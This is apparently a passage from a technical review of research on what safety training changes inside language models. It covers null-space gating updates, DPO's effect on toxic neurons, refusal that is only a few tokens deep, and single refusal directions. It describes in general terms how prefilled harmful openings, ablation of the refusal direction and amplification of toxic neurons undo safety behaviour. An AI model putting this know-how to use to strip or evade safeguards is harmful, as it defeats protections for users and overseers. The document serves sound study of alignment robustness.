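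How well a capability survives fine-tuning also depends on how long the model was pretrained. When 10% of pretraining requests were about b, a model pretrained for 50,000 steps counted b's correctly only 16% of the time, while one pretrained for 200,000 steps was almost always right. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned both models the same way to count b's, with no pattern in the data. Accuracy at counting a's fell to 11% in the first model but only to 85% in the second. The second model could already count b's, so fine-tuning had less to change.

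Fine-tuning at a lower learning rate protects old capabilities, at least as measured by outputs. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained small models of 6 million weights on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish at various learning rates. Each trained until it reached the same loss, however long that took, so that a low rate couldn't protect English merely by making the model learn less Spanish. The models with lower fine-tuning rates still forgot less English, with diminishing returns as the rate fell further.

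### Larger models

The 2023 experiments were unusually favourable to wrappers because the researchers had planted a shortcut that turned an old answer into a new one exactly. Ordinary fine-tuning data rarely contains such a shortcut. But a large model has far more capabilities, so it is more likely to have one that fits the new task. It isn't clear which difference matters more, and the later results are mixed.

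In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. Given "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", the model predicts "Rebecca", using attention heads that copy the name that appears only once. The researchers fine-tuned it on sentences that ended with the repeated name instead. After five epochs, its average preference for the correct name, measured as a difference in logits (the scores from which a model computes its probabilities), fell from 3.55 to −11.06.

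Fine-tuning had changed those heads themselves, so that they now promoted "Mark". If it had only added a wrapper, the heads would still have promoted "Rebecca" and something after them would have reversed the result. Retraining on correct sentences restored the original mechanism within a few epochs, with the same heads performing the same functions as before. The return of the same heads suggests, more strongly than the recovery in performance does, that fine-tuning had left some of the old structure in the weights.

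In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small transformer on biographies of invented people, then fine-tuned it on new people whose details, such as home town and employer, all came from one half of the possible answers. The model's recall collapsed for earlier people whose answers lay in the other half. It partly recovered as training continued, although those people never reappeared in the data, so the facts must have survived the collapse. The collapse was caused by a shift that moved the vectors for all the old facts in the same direction, towards the new answers. Subtracting this shift eliminated the collapse, but changes specific to each fact also accumulated slowly and did lasting damage.

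They found much the same in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. Fine-tuning changes each weight matrix, and the researchers subtracted the largest rank-one component of that change from every matrix in the transformer blocks. This largely reversed the collapse, while subtracting a random component of the same size had no effect. Like deleting a few neurons, this simple edit brought back a lot. But the change that hid the facts ran through the whole network, which doesn't fit the idea of a small wrapper in a late layer, and some of the forgetting was real.

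In the small transformer, a higher learning rate made the reversible collapse deeper, so a bigger drop in performance at a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that fine-tuning destroyed more. It sometimes does mean that, as in Jain and colleagues' compiled models.

In models with 6 to 7 billion weights, *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* found both reversible and apparently permanent forgetting. On Yi-6B, one unlearning method cut accuracy on the unwanted text from 78.9% to 65.4% at the lowest learning rate and 58.2% at the highest. After two other methods, a single pass of training on that text brought accuracy back to about 77%. After repeated unlearning requests, however, some models could not be repaired by relearning. In most of these cases the models had also lost much of their other ability, but one case of targeted forgetting seemed permanent.

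In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) ran base models of 7 to 14 billion weights up to a chosen layer, inserted the activations into the fine-tuned version at that layer, and ran the remaining fine-tuned layers. When the activations were inserted from a certain layer onwards, which varied between models, the output often reverted towards the base model's behaviour. The later layers can therefore still use the old representations. But the base model supplied those representations, so the experiment doesn't show that the fine-tuned model's own early layers still produce them.

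The same caution applies to repairs that use the original weights. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on medical data drastically reduced its mathematical reasoning, and that fine-tuning caused a collapse on at least one benchmark in 13 of 14 combinations of model and task. Its method tries to recover the lost abilities by comparing the fine-tuned weights with the base weights. Even if that works perfectly, the missing information might come from the base model, and an attacker who has only the fine-tuned model couldn't use the method.

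Safety training may be closer to the shortcut case than most fine-tuning is. To refuse a dangerous request, a model has to recognize the danger, which a base model can probably do already, and then produce a refusal. It doesn't have to change how it would have answered. If the results from small models generalize, light safety training should therefore leave the dangerous capability mostly intact. Those results are much less informative about unlearning, which targets the capability directly, sometimes at learning rates high enough to do damage.

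## What safety training changes in weights and activations

To refuse dangerous requests and still answer safe ones, a model needs some internal change that takes effect only when a request is dangerous. Jain and colleagues looked for that change in small models with about 3 million weights (*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, 2024). As in the 2023 counting experiments, the researchers trained the models themselves and chose their capabilities. They then repeated some of the measurements on Meta's Llama models.

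### A toy version of refusal

"Design a bomb" is a dangerous request, but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are not, because the danger depends on the combination of operation and object. Jain and colleagues built an artificial language with the same property. Each request contained two operations and a string of 15 to 25 symbols, and each operation replaced every symbol with another by a fixed rule. The strings came from two families. Eight of the ten operations used in safety training counted as unsafe with one family, but only two with the other. The correct answer to an unsafe request was a single meaningless token, repeated, that represented a refusal.

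Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning all worked on ordinary requests. Accuracy was at least 99.6% on unsafe requests, which the model had to refuse, and at least 98.6% on safe ones.

The researchers then imitated jailbreaks. One kind used an operation that safety training had never included but that did the same thing as one it had, much like translating a dangerous request into a language that the safety data doesn't cover. In these 2024 tests, the models carried out such requests with 92% to 100% accuracy without retraining, so the capability must have survived.

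The design of the experiment made that likely, though. Eight of the ten operations also appeared in safe requests, and safety training included correct answers to those requests, so it could hardly have destroyed the operations. Training on safe requests would not help preserve knowledge that is useful only for dangerous ones.

### Directions that the old weights did not use

An MLP layer begins by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix that widens it, in these models from 192 numbers to 768. Jain and colleagues compared this matrix before and after safety training, mainly in the last two of the model's six blocks. If $W_{IT}$ is the matrix after instruction tuning and $W_{ST}$ is the matrix after safety training, the change is

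$$\Delta W = W_{ST} - W_{IT}$$

A two-dimensional example shows what such a change can do. Suppose each request reaches the matrix as two numbers, one for how strongly it asks for a design and one for how dangerous the object is. "Design a cycle" might be $(3, 0)$ and "design a bomb" $(3, 2)$. Let

$$W_{IT} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

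The old matrix keeps the first number and drops the second, so it turns both requests into $(3, 0)$. Its column space, which contains every output it can produce, is the horizontal axis. Its row space, which contains the input directions it responds to, is also the horizontal axis. Its null space, which contains the inputs it turns into zero, is the vertical axis. Its left null space (the null space of $W_{IT}^\top$), which contains the output directions at right angles to all its outputs, is also the vertical axis.

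After the update, "design a cycle" still gives $(3, 0)$, but "design a bomb" gives $(3, 2)$. The change responds only to danger and writes only into an output direction that the old matrix left empty. Later layers can use the 2 to trigger a refusal, and the original 3 is still there. An update that instead subtracted the danger score from the first output would turn "design a bomb" into $(1, 0)$, which is also the output for a harmless but weaker design request. No later layer could use this output to distinguish the two requests, so that update would have destroyed information.

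To see which kind of update safety training produces, Jain and colleagues used the singular value decomposition, which splits $\Delta W$ into separate channels. For an input $a$,

$$\Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i \,(v_i^\top a)\, u_i$$

where $v_i$ is the input direction that channel $i$ responds to, $u_i$ is the output direction it writes to and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. The output directions lay largely in the old matrix's left null space, more so than in a control model that the researchers had fine-tuned only to follow instructions. The paper's abstract describes this as moving unsafe inputs into the null space of the weights, which sounds like deletion. But the measurement is about writing to output directions that the old weights didn't use, as in the example.

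This result partly follows from the matrix's shape. A matrix that maps 192 numbers to 768 can fill at most 192 of its 768 output dimensions, so a randomly chosen output direction would have about three quarters of its squared length in the left null space. The comparison with the control model therefore matters more than the raw size of the effect. Jain and colleagues also found the same pattern in the layer's second matrix, where the shape doesn't force it, because that matrix maps 768 numbers back to 192 and needn't leave any output direction empty.

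$\Delta W$ looks like a gate because of its input directions. Unsafe requests produced a large response in the strongest channels, while safe requests and successful jailbreaks produced almost none. On this account, a jailbreak fails to trigger the refusal mechanism rather than overpowering it, and the model then processes the request as it would have before safety training.

### Two clusters of activations

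If only unsafe requests set off the change, their activations should move away from those of safe requests. Jain and colleagues averaged the activations for each group to get a safe mean $\mu_S$ and an unsafe mean $\mu_U$, and then scored each request $x$ by

$$\tau(x) = \lVert \hat a(x) - \mu_U \rVert_2 - \lVert \hat a(x) - \mu_S \rVert_2$$

where $\hat a(x)$ is its activation. The score is positive if a request lies closer to the safe mean and negative if it lies closer to the unsafe one. After safety training, the two groups formed separate clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers. An algorithm that received no labels could also sort the later activations into the same two groups.

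In the last block of a model trained with DPO, the activations for unsafe requests varied mostly along a single direction. The largest singular value of their covariance matrix made up nearly 62% of the nuclear norm (the sum of all the singular values), compared with 12% for safe requests. This isn't very surprising, since the model gives all unsafe requests the same answer, which requires little distinction between them in the last layers. A probe on those layers might therefore have trouble recovering what an unsafe request asked for, even if earlier layers still encoded it.

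In the strongest test, the researchers intervened on the weights by replacing the old matrix with $W_{IT} + \alpha \Delta W$, where $\alpha = 0$ gives the model before safety training and $\alpha = 1$ the model after it. Raising $\alpha$ moved the clusters apart and changed behaviour mainly on unsafe requests. Raising it above 1 made the supervised model more resistant to jailbreaks, and the model still handled safe requests well. *LoX* (2025) later extrapolated in a similar way along the strongest directions of a safety update to protect that update from further fine-tuning.

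Jain and colleagues tested less on real models. They wrote 500 safe and 500 unsafe prompts, partly with GPT-4's help, in the same operation-plus-object form. The chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B separated the safe and unsafe prompts into clusters, while the base versions did not. In Llama-2, the weight change lay largely in the left null space of the base weights in every layer, and activations moved further for unsafe prompts than for safe ones. But Meta had not released a Llama-2 with instruction tuning alone, so the researchers subtracted the base model's weights from the chat model's. Their $\Delta W$ for Llama-2 therefore combines the changes from safety training with those from all the other training that turned the base model into an assistant.

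In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on one reading of these results, that safety training occupies its own region of weight space. They took the strongest output directions of safety updates in five Llama and Qwen models. They then fine-tuned the models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new update that lay in those directions. Updates restricted to the safety directions improved mathematical ability more than updates restricted to random directions, but they also increased harmfulness more. When the researchers trained on a mixture that was 20% harmful and then removed the safety directions from the update, mathematical ability and harmfulness fell together.

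This is good evidence that the output directions of a safety update aren't reserved for safety, which counts against trying to protect safety training by restricting changes along those directions. It is much weaker evidence about the gate, which depends on the input directions. Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful prompts and mathematics problems produce activations in overlapping subspaces, and they concluded that models don't separate the two linearly. That conclusion doesn't follow, because two groups of points can be spread over the same plane and still form clusters on opposite sides of a line.

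### Toxic words in GPT-2

Training a model to avoid offensive language differs from training it to refuse certain inputs, because the model has to keep writing and choose other words. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied what DPO does in this case, using the 24-layer GPT-2 medium.

They began by finding the parts of the model that promote toxic words. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons:

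$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

Here the key vector $k_i$ determines which residual streams $x$ activate neuron $i$, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. The neuron adds its value vector $v_i$, scaled by its activation $m_i$, to the stream. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognize toxic comments and looked for the value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Many of these vectors raised the probability of swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them from the last layer reduced the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic output.

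In this 2024 experiment, fine-tuning the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations lowered its toxicity score to 0.208. Every parameter kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old value (1 means an identical direction). The toxic value vectors were essentially unchanged but less active. Many small changes in earlier layers had added up to an offset that moved the residual stream out of the regions that activate the toxic neurons.

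To confirm that the model could still produce toxic text, Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, which makes those neurons respond more strongly. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, with almost no effect on general language quality. The neurons could therefore still cause toxic text after DPO. But the result doesn't prove that DPO had reduced toxicity by silencing them, because amplifying them this much might produce toxic text even if DPO had worked mainly in some other way.

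### The rest of the reduction

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) found that DPO worked mainly by some means other than suppressing the neurons most aligned with toxicity. They used activation patching on GPT-2 medium and three newer models. In each original model, they set the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to their average activations after DPO and changed nothing else. If DPO worked mainly by suppressing these neurons, this should have reproduced most of its effect.

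| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect | All four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

*Toxicity scores from Yang and colleagues. The share of DPO's effect refers to the 256 toxic neurons.*

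The toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction. According to Yang and colleagues, the rest comes from small shifts in activation across all the MLP neurons. These neurons fall into four groups, depending on whether their value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether their activation before DPO is positive or slightly negative. A negative activation reverses the value vector's effect, so a neuron whose vector points away from toxicity can add a little toxicity to the residual stream.

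Across the four groups, activations fall in neurons that point towards toxicity and rise in neurons that point away from it, whether the activations were initially positive or negative. Patching all four groups roughly matched DPO in two of the models and beat it in the other two.

That last result is less impressive than it looks, because the groups include only neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell during DPO. These are 52% to 58% of all neurons, and the contribution of most of the others rose. Patching only the neurons that helped should reduce toxicity almost by construction. A better test used no information from the DPO model. Yang and colleagues took the 55% of neurons most aligned with toxicity or its opposite and changed their activations by just 1% in the direction their account predicts. Toxicity fell at least as far as under DPO in all four models, though the text matched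 reference continuations slightly less well.

Both papers support the view that DPO leaves the toxic capability in place, but they disagree about how DPO suppresses it. Lee and colleagues conjectured that DPO's change is spread so thinly because DPO penalizes drifting from the original model, whereas ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty and can build a wrapper in the late layers. Neither paper tested this conjecture directly.

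### Small, narrow and selective changes

Descriptions of safety training as "minimal" or "superficial" often conflate three properties. A change can be small, meaning that the weights hardly move; narrow, meaning that it affects only a few neurons, layers or directions; or selective, meaning that it matters only for certain inputs. A change with one of these properties need not have either of the others. The DPO change in GPT-2, for example, was small but not narrow.

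A small change to the weights can still be harmful. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, added random noise to each weight matrix in the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, equal in size to the change from post-training (all the fine-tuning that turned the base model into an assistant). Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%, whereas the post-trained model scored 64.5%. In the seven pairs of base and instruct models that Altaf measured, the two sets of weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The same figure for GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence that its capabilities survived. However, Lee and colleagues also reported tiny absolute differences, so their change was probably much smaller.

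Whether fine-tuning's changes look narrow depends heavily on what researchers count. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning and DPO changed only 5% to 30% of a model's parameters, but these were scattered through nearly every matrix. Rounding may explain some of the sparsity. In Altaf's first training runs with low-precision weights, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed because the format rounded small updates away.

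The evidence is equally mixed on how many directions fine-tuning changes the weights in. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that full safety fine-tuning changes the weights in many directions, even though a few seem to govern safety behaviour. Altaf found that both descriptions can fit the same update. In one fine-tuned Qwen model, almost every direction counted as active, yet the strongest accounted for 4.2% of the update's energy (its squared size), compared with 0.6% for noise.

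Finding a few dominant directions in $\Delta W$ isn't enough to identify a safety mechanism either. Altaf trained one model with DPO on real preferences and another after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs. The first model learned the preferences and the second learned nothing useful, but the two weight updates had almost the same shape. Interpreting a dominant direction therefore requires a control like this one.

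Studies also differ on which layers matter. Jain and colleagues found the clearest clusters in deep layers. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) reports that patching middle-layer activations from Llama 3.2 Instruct into its base model transferred much of the aligned behaviour. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) finds the change from safety training in shallower layers than the change from other tasks. These findings may be compatible, because each layer adds to the residual stream and early changes can accumulate into a large separation later on. A middle-layer activation also reflects every earlier layer, so patching it can't show which weights fine-tuning changed.

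The same internal change on every prompt can alter a model's behaviour on only some of them. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a model trained to behave differently when its prompt contained a trigger. The researchers learned one fixed vector and added it at the final token of every prompt, without updating the weights. The model still changed its behaviour only when the trigger was there, at least on prompts like those in training. A plausible explanation is that the vector makes an attention head attend to the trigger if it is present, and otherwise has no effect. Similarly, the offset that Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2 might be much the same for every prompt but matter only when the residual stream would otherwise have activated toxic neurons. This is a guess, because they measured the offset on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

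For the toy models, by contrast, there is direct evidence that $\Delta W$ itself responds selectively. It acts as a gate, but it could do so even if the capability behind it were gone. The successful jailbreaks are better evidence that the capability is intact, since they made the models carry out the unsafe task.

A change spread across many weights can be concentrated in the activations. The offset in GPT-2 came from many neurons in many layers, but by layer 19 it appeared as a fairly consistent shift in one direction. Someone who could find and reverse that shift wouldn't need to find all those neurons to undo the change. Research on the refusal direction suggests that refusal has a similar weakness.

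## How few components refusal depends on

Researchers often call refusal shallow, but they measure different things. Some count the tokens of a reply that safety training affects, some count the directions in activation space that refusal depends on, and others count the attention heads and MLP layers that produce it. These counts need not agree, because the first few tokens of a reply might determine whether a model refuses even if half its layers help produce the refusal.

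### The first few tokens of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call safety alignment shallow if it changes the base model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of a reply. They took 330 harmful requests, paired each with a harmful answer, and compared the aligned and base models at every position $k$ in the answer:

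$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer up to that point, and $\pi$ gives a model's probabilities for the next token. The divergence is zero when the two models give the next token the same probabilities. In 2024 measurements of Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

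Some of that drop may be unrelated to safety, since text usually gets easier to predict as it goes on, which makes any two competent models agree more. But the same account also fits the models' behaviour in these 2024 tests, where supplying the opening of the harmful answer raised the share of harmful replies from near zero to over 50%.

A base model can look safe if its reply is made to begin with a few words of refusal. In a 2024 test, the base version of Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when its reply had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma 7B, the figure fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining had already taught these models how a reply with that opening usually continues, so safety training could prevent most harmful answers by making the opening more probable.

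Ordinary training does little to teach a model more than this. Qi and colleagues point out that people rarely write examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal is almost never penalized for how it would continue a harmful opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) makes a mathematical version of this argument for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Given a long enough opening, the base model already predicts the rest of the reply well, so the later tokens contribute little to the gradient. Each update barely changes those predictions, so the later tokens contribute little to the next update too.

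More recent models have the same weakness. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that 25 tokens of a harmful answer could cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%, including in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

Training can extend the effect further into a reply. Qi and colleagues proposed training on examples that begin harmfully and then recover. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Gemma-2-9B trained this way. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, it refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the benchmark, while the ordinary version refused at most 1.3%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much safety training lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe reply. Between positions 20 and 100, the average drop was 3.3 with its baseline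 method and 9.0 with training in stages. If these are natural logarithms, even a drop of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely, so the baseline also had an effect beyond the opening.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, accepted that a short span determines how a reply goes and tried to make better use of it. Their models write a brief assessment of the user's intent, then a one-word decision, then the reply. When the researchers set the decision to "refuse", every reply was safe, even before training. The format alone raised Llama-3.1-8B's average safety score in multi-turn attacks from 59.9% to 66.3%. Reinforcement learning on the decision then raised it to 90.4%, but wrongful refusals on one test rose from 8.0% to 20.4%. Refusal in these models still depends on a few tokens, though the models now write an assessment first.

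### Recognizing harm partway through

A model that has stopped refusing may still internally represent its reply as harmful. Zhang and colleagues interrupted replies at various points, inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and trained linear probes on the activations at that marker. The probes distinguished harmful from harmless replies with over 99.5% accuracy in several model families. Probes on the last token the model had written were less accurate.

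Probe accuracy alone is weak evidence about what the model uses, but inserting the marker also made most of the better-aligned models refuse again without further training. Claude Sonnet 4 refused over 95% of the time, even 500 tokens into a harmful answer. The refusal mechanism could therefore still use the information, but seldom did so in the middle of a reply without the marker.

This doesn't mean that safety training affected the model's behavior far into the reply, because hundreds of tokens of harmful text are easier to recognize than a disguised request, and a base model could probably recognize them too.

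### One direction or several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for a direction in activation space that controls refusal. The researchers generated many candidates by computing the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts at each layer, using token positions just after the request. They chose among the candidates by ablation, removing each activation's component along the candidate and checking whether the model stopped refusing. This is a stricter test than checking whether a candidate separates the two groups of prompts. According to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), the 2024 experiments showed that a single direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal across models.

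Later work supports a weaker claim. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Most pairs had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were nearly at right angles. Yet adding any of them to the activations produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Ablation showed that several refusal components remained.

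In a space with 4,000 dimensions, unrelated directions usually have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so directions with a similarity of 0.5 have a lot in common. They would have this similarity if each were the sum of a shared part and an equally long part specific to one kind of refusal. The paper reaches a similar conclusion by splitting the activations into many separate features, some shared by all kinds of refusal and some not.

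The shared part may not depend on the details of the transformer. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a single rotation maps a transformer's refusal direction into the activation space of Falcon-Mamba, a language model without attention, where the direction still controls refusal.

An aligned model usually both recognizes harmful prompts as harmful and refuses them, so the difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts can mix harm recognition with refusal. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* cites Zhao and colleagues (2025), who separated the two and found harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and refusal at later positions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found the same separation in gpt-oss, where the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.16. Adding the harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's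 judgments, but a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B disappeared in a better-controlled test, so the causal evidence comes from one model. If models do represent harm and refusal separately, ablating the refusal direction could leave harm recognition intact.

### Which layers produce the direction

Even if refusal depended on one direction, many layers could contribute to it. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) removed the refusal direction from the outputs of individual attention and MLP layers in four models and measured how much refusal fell. Removing it from 10 to 13 layers, or 28% to 48% of those considered, produced 88% to 101% of the full effect. Removing it from all the other layers barely reduced refusal in Gemma-2 2B and Phi-4-mini. It still reduced refusal somewhat in Qwen3-4B and a 24-billion-parameter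 Mistral model, which suggests that those two models have backup routes to refusal.

Attention layers made the largest individual contributions, while MLP contributions were smaller and more spread out. Two of Qwen's MLP layers contributed negatively to the refusal direction. A dozen whole layers is a fairly broad mechanism, though only some of the heads and neurons in each may matter.

Siu and colleagues also call the direction sparse because about half of its coordinates are enough to reproduce most of the effect. They kept the largest coordinates until these made up 95% of the squared length, which took 51% to 54% of them. Random draws from a normal distribution would have taken about 55%, so the direction is barely sparser than a random one. As a control, they rotated the direction at random and repeated the test, and the rotated direction had little effect on refusal. We would expect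 that whether or not the original direction is sparse, because a random rotation produces an unrelated direction.

The refusal direction can carry other information too. Removing it from every upstream layer in Phi-4-mini lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 22 percentage points, compared with only 2 when the removal was limited to the selected layers and coordinates.

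Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked for smaller components in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. In each model, a component in a middle layer starts the refusal, and attention heads across later layers strengthen it. Disabling the first component suppressed most of the later contributions that Frank tested. Frank describes this component as a trigger rather than a complete refusal mechanism, so refusal may start at one component but still depend on many others.

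### Three ways of training refusal

Frank and Siu and colleagues studied models that others had trained. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), Nguyen, Dras and Naseem fine-tuned base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways to see how the training method affects refusal. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The second, reasoning-augmented SFT (Ra-SFT), used examples in which reasoning about whether the request is safe comes before the answer. The third, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), used preferred and rejected responses, as DPO does, but without a frozen copy of the starting model.

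The data also differed. SFT and Ra-SFT used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 from a safety dataset called BeaverTails. ORPO needs pairs of responses, so it used 11,179 examples, all from BeaverTails. The paper presents the data as matched, but any difference between ORPO and the other methods could come from ORPO's use of much more safety data.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | StrongREJECT attacks that succeed | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
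|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None (base) | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | Ra-SFT | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None (base) | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | Ra-SFT | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None (base) | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
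| | Ra-SFT | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

*Behaviour after each kind of training, from Nguyen and colleagues. Lower is better in every column.*

ORPO gave the best protection against attacks, although its lead over Ra-SFT on StrongREJECT is within the margin of error for Qwen. Models trained with SFT refused 36% to 62% of harmless prompts that look dangerous. Gemma trained with Ra-SFT refused under 1% of these prompts, but it was far more vulnerable to WildJailbreak attacks than Gemma trained with ORPO.

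Nguyen and colleagues then compared the refusal directions, computed from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In all three models, the SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than to the Ra-SFT direction. In Llama and Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless activations peaked in the middle layers after SFT and ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after Ra-SFT. In Gemma, the gap after ORPO was largest in late layers. Ra-SFT may differ partly because a model that often reasons before it answers has less need to compute a refusal by the end of the prompt.

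To find the components behind refusal, the researchers patched activations between harmful and harmless prompts. They tested only the five most influential layers of each model, so they would have missed a component whose layer had little effect as a whole. A component with a score near 1 carries almost all of the difference in the model's preference for refusing, and one with a negative score works against refusal.

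The same training method can concentrate refusal in a few components of one model and spread it across many in another. In Llama, the most influential component after SFT was a single attention head that counteracted refusal, at −0.33. After Ra-SFT it was one MLP layer, at +0.90, and after ORPO the effect was spread over several MLP layers. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO both spread refusal almost evenly, with every tested component scoring between +0.24 and +0.47. The pattern after Ra-SFT was much less even, with one MLP layer at −0.44 and another at +0.25. In Qwen, MLP layers were the most influential whatever the training method.

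Each combination of method and starting model was trained only once, so we can't tell how much the results would change if the training were repeated. Measurements of the same trained model also varied. Between two runs of the Gemma ORPO model, its responses to 18 of the 256 harmless prompts changed from refusals to answers.

The researchers also added the refusal direction to the activations to see what it controlled. In the Gemma model trained with Ra-SFT, adding it where the direction was strong cut the attack success rate from 36.0% to 17.2%. Adding it where patching had shown the largest effects cut the rate only from 38.0% to 32.8%. In the Qwen SFT model, adding it where the direction was strong cut the rate from 32.8% to 5.6% but also halved accuracy on a small MMLU sample. Accuracy fell to zero in the Llama models trained with SFT or ORPO. Guessing would score 25%, so these models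 must have stopped giving valid answers, which is different from losing the knowledge.

Interventions on single heads didn't work well in either Gemma or Llama. The Llama result is weak evidence, because the model's output was broken even with the intervention strength set to zero, which should have changed nothing. This was probably due to a bug in the code.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that safety training faces a trilemma between three desirable properties: refusal is spread over many components, steering towards safety leaves general ability intact, and small targeted edits can correct mistakes. None of their methods achieved all three. But they fault Ra-SFT for longer outputs and ORPO for over-refusal, and neither flaw clearly violates the properties as they define them. Gemma trained with ORPO comes close to all three. Its refusal was spread out, its MMLU accuracy barely changed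 under steering, and an intervention at a few layers cut over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4% while successful attacks rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. The study shows that these methods didn't combine the properties well, but it gives no reason to think that doing so is impossible.

### Safety subspaces and a thin gate

If refusal depends mainly on a thin gate, we might expect safety training to have its own region of weight space. Ponkshe and colleagues found no such region when they restricted or removed updates along safety training's strongest output directions. Ponkshe and colleagues also compared whole updates with one another. They took the strongest output directions of two updates, stored them as the columns of $Q_V$ and $Q_W$, and measured the overlap:

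$$\mathrm{MSO} = \frac{\lVert Q_V^\top Q_W \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)}$$

where $k_V$ and $k_W$ are the numbers of directions. The result is 0 if the two sets are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. Alignment and harmful fine-tuning push safety in opposite ways, so a safety subspace should make their updates overlap the most. Instead, the greatest overlap was between updates from harmful examples and from mathematics problems. When the researchers used models they had tuned only for safety, the safety update overlapped most with the mathematics update.

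This contradicts the idea that a gate can be found among the strongest directions of a weight update, but a gate could still exist. Two updates that each have 100 strong directions and share 99 of them have an overlap of 0.99, even if a direction they don't share controls refusal. Like the earlier tests, the overlap measure ignores input directions, and it also doesn't distinguish a change towards refusal from a change away from it.

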